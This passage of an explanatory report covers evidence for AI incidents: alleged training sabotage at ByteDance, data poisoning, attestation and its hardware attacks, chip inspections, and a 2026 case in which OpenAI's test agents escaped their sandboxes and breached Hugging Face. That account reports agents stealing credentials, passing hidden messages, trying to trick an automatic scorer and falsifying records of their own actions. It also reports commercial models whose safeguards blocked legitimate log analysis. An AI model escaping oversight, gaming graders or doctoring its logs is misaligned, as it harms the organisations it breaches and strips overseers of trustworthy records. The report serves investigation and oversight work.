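| Differs from the log | Agrees with the clean machine | A passing fault, or a change that acts rarely or that someone has since removed |

In the second case, investigators can tell the two explanations apart by hashing the installed software and comparing the result with the hash of the approved copy. In the third, they may have only login records and the machine's error history as evidence.

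### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage from inside a training cluster comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for having "maliciously interfered" with the training of a research project. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes the company as saying that commercial projects and its main large models were unaffected. ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

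字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports that Tian admitted in an October 2026 podcast to stopping or freezing another intern's program about five times over roughly ten days, using code he had asked GPT to write. He said the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs, and he denied that his own actions were "poisoning".

Former colleagues published a much more serious version the same day. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's reconstruction based on their report, stresses that this is one side's account and that Tian had not yet responded. The colleagues say the interference began in March 2024, when training features on shared storage were altered in a way that kept routine statistics looking normal. It then allegedly moved to a video model training on about a hundred machines. Runs that had lasted days began to fail within hours. One machine would produce absurd values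 while the other 99 worked, then pass every test when engineers examined it alone. The team worked around the clock for more than two months and suspected the network and the numerical software. According to the report, Tian attended the daily meetings where they discussed what to check next.

The colleagues date the discovery to the early morning of 30 July. An engineer examining a machine that had repeatedly shown faults found that a standard library for distributing training data differed from the official version. The change made the order of the data impossible to reproduce. Login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had logged in during the relevant period. He reportedly told his manager that he had logged in to study the code. The next day, investigators found scripts in his storage that the colleagues say matched the faults of the preceding months.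 Some of the scripts allegedly reset the modification dates of changed files.

If this account is right, comparing the hashes of installed libraries with a gold image would have exposed the altered file without a replay, whatever its modification date. A replay would have helped only on a clean machine, because a copy of the altered environment would have contained the same change. The login record identified one account but not what its user did, so the accusation also depends on the recovered scripts. No neutral examination of those scripts is public. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) looked into three people named as witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the paper on the video model. This is better evidence for the document's origin than for its technical claims.

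The trial court found that Tian had breached his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit all his intern wages, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*. A breach of contract fits either version of events. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports on another Chinese case, which it describes as Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. An engineer surnamed Wang received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan.

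### Poisoned data passes a perfect replay

A replay repeats the original run, so comparing the two won't reveal poisoned data that was already in the declared dataset. If a document in that dataset plants a backdoor, an honest run and an honest replay both train on it, and their hashes match. Nguyen and colleagues caught corrupted data only because it differed from the data in the declared plan.

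A small amount of poisoned data may be enough to corrupt a model. In the Anthropic experiment, the same 250 documents were enough for both the smallest model and the largest, which was more than twenty times as large. Banerjee and Aarne also cite tests on 24 leading models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly. Inspecting samples of the data is unlikely to reveal so few documents. If 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one, and may not recognise it.

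If an attacker trains the model on a document missing from the declared data, exact replay will reveal it through the hashes. Donaghy and colleagues therefore promise certainty about what went into a model, but not that the contents are harmless. If somebody later identifies a poisoned document, the company can use the recorded order to find the step at which the model was first trained on it, return to the last checkpoint before that step and train again without the document. This means repeating most of the run if the document came early.

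## Can an outsider check the records without trusting the operator?

A company under suspicion can enter false events in a tamper-evident log if it runs the machine that writes the log, and witnesses will still countersign the tree heads. Suppose a regulator asks whether an AI company served only the model that had passed its safety tests. The company could produce a consistent log with the right manifest hash for every day of the year, regardless of what its servers were running. Replaying some of the answers would expose the lie, but only if the regulator had the weights or trusted the machine that did the replay.

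The outsider may be a customer, a regulator or an independent incident investigator. Each needs evidence from a source the operator cannot alter, such as a chip that signs statements about its own software, or cameras and inspectors in the building.

### From start-up to signed report

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the operator's administrators. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operator never holds. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two current versions for servers, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's AI chips extend this protection to the weights, prompts and answers in their memory,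 and encrypt the links between chips.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside. It usually works as follows:

1. Before each piece of software starts, beginning with the firmware, the machine hashes it. It combines the result with a stored value, r, so that r(new) = H(r(old), hash of the software). This builds a hash chain of everything the machine has started.
2. The outsider sends a fresh random number, to rule out an old report.
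3. The chip puts the random number and the final value into a report and signs it with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret built into the hardware.
4. The outsider checks the signature, then checks the chipmaker's certificate for the key. A valid certificate means that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The outsider compares the value in the report with a published list of approved software, and sends data or decryption keys only if it matches.

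A logging program can use the same procedure. It creates its signing key inside the protected environment and includes the public key in the attestation report. An auditor then knows which program signed the entries, and an administrator cannot forge an entry by hand. But the program records whatever it receives, so an operator who controls the other machines can still send it false events. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that attestation proves only which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

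In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) applied attestation to training. Their software used a server's security chip to tie hashes of the code and training data to the resulting weights. It worked only for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, and only with public data on Microsoft's cloud. No third party had audited it, and it could not detect poisoned data.

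### Apple's public list of server software

Apple has used attestation at scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers and, according to ConductAtlas' *Verifiable Transparency and Public Software Inspection*, a log of every version it deploys. Before a phone sends a request, it checks that the server's attested software is in the log. To run a version that secretly copied prompts, Apple would have to list it where researchers could find it, because phones won't send requests to a server running unlisted software.

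Until recently, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia's AI chips and Intel processors. InfoQ (2026) points out that Apple neither owns nor operates this infrastructure, which makes Apple an outsider too. To guard against tampered hardware, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

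Apple designed the system for privacy, so it is of limited use to an investigator. The servers keep no user data after they answer, so an investigator has no stored answers to replay to check for hidden weights. The public log shows which software could have handled a request, but not what happened to the request.

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that affects Meta's Private Processing, which serves AI features in WhatsApp. An attacker can let a user's device verify a genuine server while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The device can confirm that the right software is running somewhere, but not that it is connected to that machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the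 attack.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025 and 2026 researchers published several attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this with equipment costing less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with all current security updates and could then sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from an AI chip in a different computer.

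*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a further attack in September. It uses a device that makes a server read outdated memory as if it were current, and an attacker can install the device in minutes. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under $200 and that the effect on AMD's system is more limited.

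The chipmakers do not dispute the findings, but say that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory, so a software update could not remove it. AMD has made an exception for a different flaw that also requires physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 as an extra precaution.

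Some attacks need no physical access. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on a flaw called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD's reports by manipulating the server's firmware.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a customer who fears hackers or a rogue administrator working remotely, since neither can touch the machine. It is little help to a regulator who suspects the company that owns the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains the problem: the design treats the host's software as untrusted but assumes the host will not tamper with the hardware, and one company usually controls both. A valid report is therefore good evidence that outsiders have not tampered with the system, but weak evidence that the operator has not. A stolen key makes this worse, because a thief can use it on other machines until the chipmaker revokes it.

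Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to do so. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier, and a verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches one in a certificate. In tests this check added about five milliseconds. An attacker with a key from a machine at home could no longer use it to pose as a machine in Google's data centre, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the original processor. But Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's own machines, so the scheme helps only those who already trust the organisation.

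### Inspecting a sample of chips

If the operator may be the attacker, someone else has to watch the hardware. Several proposals for this come from research on international agreements under which one government would have to check another's AI data centres.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design for detecting large training runs that break agreed rules. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator must supply the record of a training run that would have produced the hashed weights, and the inspectors check the record by replaying parts of the run.

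Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. For a run that lasts a year, with checks designed to catch it within 30 days of its end, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections per year, s, simplifies to

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−30f)))

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the operator's chips that took part, and f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day. Shavit suggested one snapshot every ten days, so f is 0.1 and a chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. If an operator uses about 4,000 of its 100,000 chips for the run, 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching it. If it uses only 82, inspectors need nearly 3,000.

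Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. It leaves out the time operators may lose when one chip freezes and others have to wait for it.

The design was never ready to install because many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and firmware could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit foresaw that an operator with unlimited physical access could defeat attestation, and relied on inspections to find the damage. The recent attacks weaken that safeguard because an operator could remove a device from the memory slots before the inspectors arrived, and the chip itself might look untouched.

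### Watching the whole facility

Continuous monitoring could close this gap. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation from every processor, AI chip and network card with tamper-evident cameras and logged access to the rooms. Outsiders could view the camera records, so an operator who opened a server to attach a device would have to explain the footage or its absence. The operator could then prove, for example, that it was serving a model with particular safeguards, without revealing the weights.

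Many of the parts exist, but Aarne says engineers still have to work out how to combine them. Governments also cannot require such a data centre until someone writes precise standards for it. The proposal includes no cost estimate. Its protection depends on cameras that cover every server and on someone outside the company checking them.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, address what happens when the monitored company or state will not show its data to anyone. Their scheme has four steps:

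1. The chips, or separate devices on the network, hash the code, weights and other data that a computation uses, and the other side receives the hashes.
2. When the other side wants to check a computation, the owner sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the earlier hashes and run tests on it. The other side can keep some of its tests secret.
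4. Only the results leave the neutral data centre.

The paper deliberately assumes conditions that make verification hard: developers can train large models across many small data centres, better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power needed, and militaries and intelligence agencies will also have to submit to checks. It judges that rules on data centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Designing and deploying the network devices might take only months, because they don't need the most advanced chips. New security features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough machines. The cost of the network devices at scale is unknown.

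### Declared and undeclared computing

Even a perfect check of the records can't show whether the operator recorded everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, therefore separates declared from undeclared computing. A verifier has to establish that the operator's account of declared computing is accurate and that the models, data and code meet the rules. The verifier also has to rule out undeclared computing, which could involve hidden jobs at known sites or entire hidden sites.

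The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months. It describes six largely independent ways of checking:

| Method | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
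| Sensors, such as power meters | Show how much computing a site did, while separate computers replay part of the declared work | Needs a trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions may reveal a violation | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence services | May find hidden sites or false declarations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

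The sensors let an auditor check a site's declared computing against a physical estimate. Suppose power readings suggest that a site did 100 million chip-hours of computing in 90 days, but its declared jobs account for only 90 million. The missing 10 million chip-hours would keep about 4,600 chips busy for the whole period. The gap could be a secret training run, but it could also come from inefficient software or an error in the power estimate. An auditor whose estimate could be off by 10 million chip-hours cannot reliably detect a run of this size.

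Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. The paper predicts that operators will be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. It argues that states could still become confident in the results, because a cheat would have to defeat several methods at once.

### Objections to outside checks

Companies and states may refuse outside checks, arguing that these expose their secrets. Hashes alone reveal very little, and Shavit would let a cautious operator remove the storage from its chips before sending them to a neutral inspection site. But a neutral data centre that tests a model holds a copy that many thieves would want, and Harack and colleagues still list securing such a site against all parties as an area for research. The objection therefore has considerable force against sending in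 complete weights, but little against sharing tree heads or attestation reports.

Reliance on one chipmaker is harder to avoid. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's protected mode, describes it as a proprietary and highly complex system that outsiders can hardly inspect. A rival government might also suspect the chipmaker of building in a way to bypass the checks. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest running chip-based and network-based checks in parallel, so that nobody has to trust either one alone. Apple requires two independent vendors for similar reasons. This approach protects well against a dishonest or careless supplier, but less well against an operator with physical access, who can tamper with both vendors' hardware in the same room.

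An operator can also do its forbidden computing somewhere else. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the few factories that make them, but this would miss chips sold before tracking began. Satellite images, financial audits and intelligence work can help find large hidden sites, which need buildings and power. Small sites are harder to find, and they will matter more if training across many sites becomes efficient. Hidden sites are less of a problem for an investigator asking whether a particular server leaked or altered a model, because that server is at a known site. The problem arises again if a thief copies the weights to hardware that nobody monitors.

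Finally, the monitoring may miss events. A network tap records traffic only on the links it is attached to, and a snapshot captures only one moment. If an intruder misuses an eight-chip server for two hours, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that any of them takes one during that time is only about 6%. Shavit's numbers work for large training runs because those occupy many chips for months. More frequent snapshots would catch more but also interrupt more work.

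Comparing independent totals, such as power use and declared jobs, can reveal large omissions but not a single altered checkpoint or a one-terabyte theft, because these use a negligible share of a large site's computing. To detect these, an outsider would do better to require attested logging programs on the storage servers and at the gateway, with cameras on the machines that run them. Even then, the outsider has to confirm that data has no other route out of the building.

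## What did the logs show in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face had to start its investigation from its own logs. OpenAI had logs of the rest of what happened, but neither company realised this until a week after the intrusion ended.

### The intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and got software packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, then entered Hugging Face's systems using exposed credentials and flaws in its software.

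Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained full control of at least one, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with reduced safeguards. The estimate comes from a review by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research.

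| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet | |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep; the test continues | |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has gained administrator access to Artifactory | |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | |
| 9–10 July | | First actions in the log that Hugging Face later recovers from an outside machine |
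| 11–13 July | Staff do not know about the breach | Agents enter production systems |
| 16 July | | Public disclosure, author unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity; staff start stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company | Confirms matches with its own investigation |
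| 21 July | Publicly names its own models as the source | |

### Alerts that did not stop the test

In a port sweep, a program tries many network ports to see which services respond. OpenAI's staff traced the sweep of 27 June to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

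The monitoring tool detected the activity and the responders largely understood it, but they made the wrong decision. A test of hacking skills produces suspicious traffic by design, so it is easy to accept the test as a harmless explanation. A tamper-evident log would have made no difference, because nobody doubted that the alert was real.

On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised user, new programs and altered settings, all signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with the known flaw blocked. Tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC an agent reached the internet again.

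The 27 June responders had found the message board, but the leaders of the 5 July response did not grasp its importance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that in late May another internal team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. People at OpenAI had the information, but it did not reach those who could have connected it and kept the tests switched off.

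The alert that finally led to an investigation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It concerned unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role.

Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

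### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort through security signals and pick out related ones. The agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the response that weekend was slower.

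The disclosure described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents, apparently built on software for security research. This was close to the truth, but Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It considered either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one, and did not mention that the intrusion might have come from a developer's own test.

Hugging Face also said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The claim about images and packages is stronger because it describes a check that the files passed, while the claim about models and datasets depends on how thoroughly the company looked.

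Much of the detail came from some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face retrieved while it was stopping the intrusion. The logs were on a machine at Modal, a cloud company, where the agents had taken over a customer's program and used it as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

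noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Day | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The first two days account for 28% of the total. According to OpenAI's timeline, they came before 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first returned confidential data to the agents. Hugging Face's own logs could have shown little of this preparation.

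The agents had controlled that machine, so its log was not reliable enough by itself. Hugging Face compared the entries with its own platform logs. Actions that appear only in the recovered log are less certain.

The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs and could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that the total counts attempts, most of which failed. The start date may depend on which actions are counted. OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran in the Modal customer's program to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after Hugging Face's first entry. Hugging Face also counted the agents' submissions to an evaluation, which may explain the difference.

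AI agents also make investigations harder because they can write false statements without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent may note that a password worked when it did not. In SANS's *SEC536*, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident warns that an investigator may reconstruct an attack path that a model hallucinated, and would rather rebuild the affected systems from known-good copies. Rebuilding is a sound way to remove an intruder, but a company still needs to reconstruct the attack to find out whose data the intruder saw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test.

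Hugging Face also used AI to analyze the logs, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

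### How the two cases became one

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's investigators traced the agents to an account on a storage platform that the company calls "Organization 1". The agents had stored tools and stolen data there. Responders kept copies of the account's public files when they removed them, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the copies.

They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had replaced two of them during its own response. It also said its investigation had turned up the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

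| Match | How strong it is | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Strong evidence of a link, if they were secret before the intrusion | A thief can pass credentials on, and the agents also used some that anyone could find online |
| OpenAI's hostname | Strong evidence that the server was involved, weak evidence of who controlled it | A hacker could have used the server as a relay |
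| The Organization 1 account | Moderate, because it is one specific account | Its login details had leaked publicly, so a stranger could have used it |

OpenAI's report rightly says only that the first match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. All three matches together make a coincidence very unlikely, but a hacker who had broken into OpenAI's Artifactory server could also have left all three traces. The trail also led to the Modal customer's machine, though that customer was a victim.

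The agents' transcripts, which contain their commands and written reasoning, confirmed which models were involved. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only OpenAI had these transcripts, so Hugging Face could not have identified the models as confidently from its own logs. Separating the research model's work from that of GPT-5.6 Sol also required OpenAI's run records.

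The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) said the same when it named its models on 21 July. The outside investigators found that, before the attack, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers. As in Ding's case, a log of file access could not have established their motive.

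Action logs can still provide some evidence of intent. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agent had marked every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud service as a simulation. That fits an intruder exploring what is possible better than one trying to cause damage.

### Why a second set of logs mattered

METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had falsified some of the records of their own actions. Investigators therefore need to check the transcripts against records that someone else holds, as they would with any log an intruder can write to. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside investigators saw no successful change to the source copies of their transcripts, but almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July.

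Hugging Face's logs provide an independent check on this part of the account. They may not be fully reliable, because the agents had administrator-level access to some of the company's clusters. But to hide an action at Hugging Face completely, the agents would have had to make consistent changes at both companies and on the outside machine.

No comparable check of what happened inside OpenAI after 13 July is public. The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that period, and Hugging Face's logs do not cover OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate key findings. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that the public evidence would be consistent with agents having hidden lasting copies of themselves in OpenAI's systems, or even taken their own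 weights out of those systems. Patel doubts that this happened, and nobody has presented evidence that it did. To rule it out, an investigator would need complete records of outbound traffic and of access to the weights, from systems the agents did not control.

The choice of analyst matters for the same reason. METR and Redwood Research used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, although it was one of the models under investigation. They did not notice it lying about the transcripts, but said it might have done so without their catching it. Hugging Face avoided this particular conflict of interest, partly by accident, when it switched to a model from another developer.

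### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI now requires them for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It is also adding:

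- a common minimum of monitoring for accounts, networks and administrative actions across its research systems
- more sensors on individual machines, and decoys
- tools that let responders stop every test of a given type across the company
- clearer rules about which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it

The most severe alerts from the reasoning monitors now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI aims to send the notification within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If these rules had applied to the alert of 19 July and everyone had met the deadlines, the tests would have stopped by about 13:00 UTC, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets.

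OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood review did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI says it used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Monitors tuned this way should do well on this incident but may do worse on a new kind of attack. The estimate also doesn't cover how many false alarms staff would have to handle in an ordinary week.

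Paging responders earlier would have helped only if they had acted on the alert. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the breach, which is far more notice than the new monitors would have given. Whether the 30-minute rule would have stopped that run depends on how the responders applied it. They knew the activity was real, so a strict reading would have required them to pause the test. But if they had regarded the activity as normal for a hacking test, they could have called the alert a false positive and let the run continue.

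## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the intrusion, and told the public a day later. It also informed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and the state laws mostly apply only after someone gets hurt.

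### The main rules

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Does the public hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A "serious incident" | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No duty to publish |
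| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | Developers of the most advanced models | A state office | 72 hours | New York: $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Reports go to the state |
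| EU's NIS2 directive | A cyber incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | Mostly larger companies in listed sectors, including cloud and data centre services | National authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice, a month for a final report | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important companies | Authorities may tell the public |
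| EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A personal-data breach that puts people at risk | Whoever controls the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Affected people hear if the risk to them is high |
| US securities rules | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Listed companies | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after the company finds it material | Depends on the case | Yes |
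| US cyber incident law for critical infrastructure, CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | Companies in critical sectors | The cybersecurity agency CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Subpoena, then court action | No |

CIRCIA dates from 2022, but its deadlines don't apply until a final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 date for that rule and rescheduled it for May 2026. EU countries implement NIS2 through national laws, so details differ between them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

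The last four rules in the table predate the concern about AI models and cover weight theft only incidentally. Weights are not normally personal data, so stealing only the weights does not trigger a GDPR notice. It probably does trigger a securities filing if the company is listed, because investors would want to know that a competitor may have its main product.

### The EU's deadlines

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention hacking or stolen weights.

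The Code of Practice does mention them. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) sets these deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules

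The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The Code's definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, by an outsider or by the model itself. An investigator who finds an unexplained read of the weight files therefore does not have to prove that the data left the company's systems before the company reports the incident. Outbound records often can't show whether the data left.

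Signing the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta declined in July 2025. A company that has not signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it can dispute how many days that allows and whether a theft of model weights counts as a serious incident.

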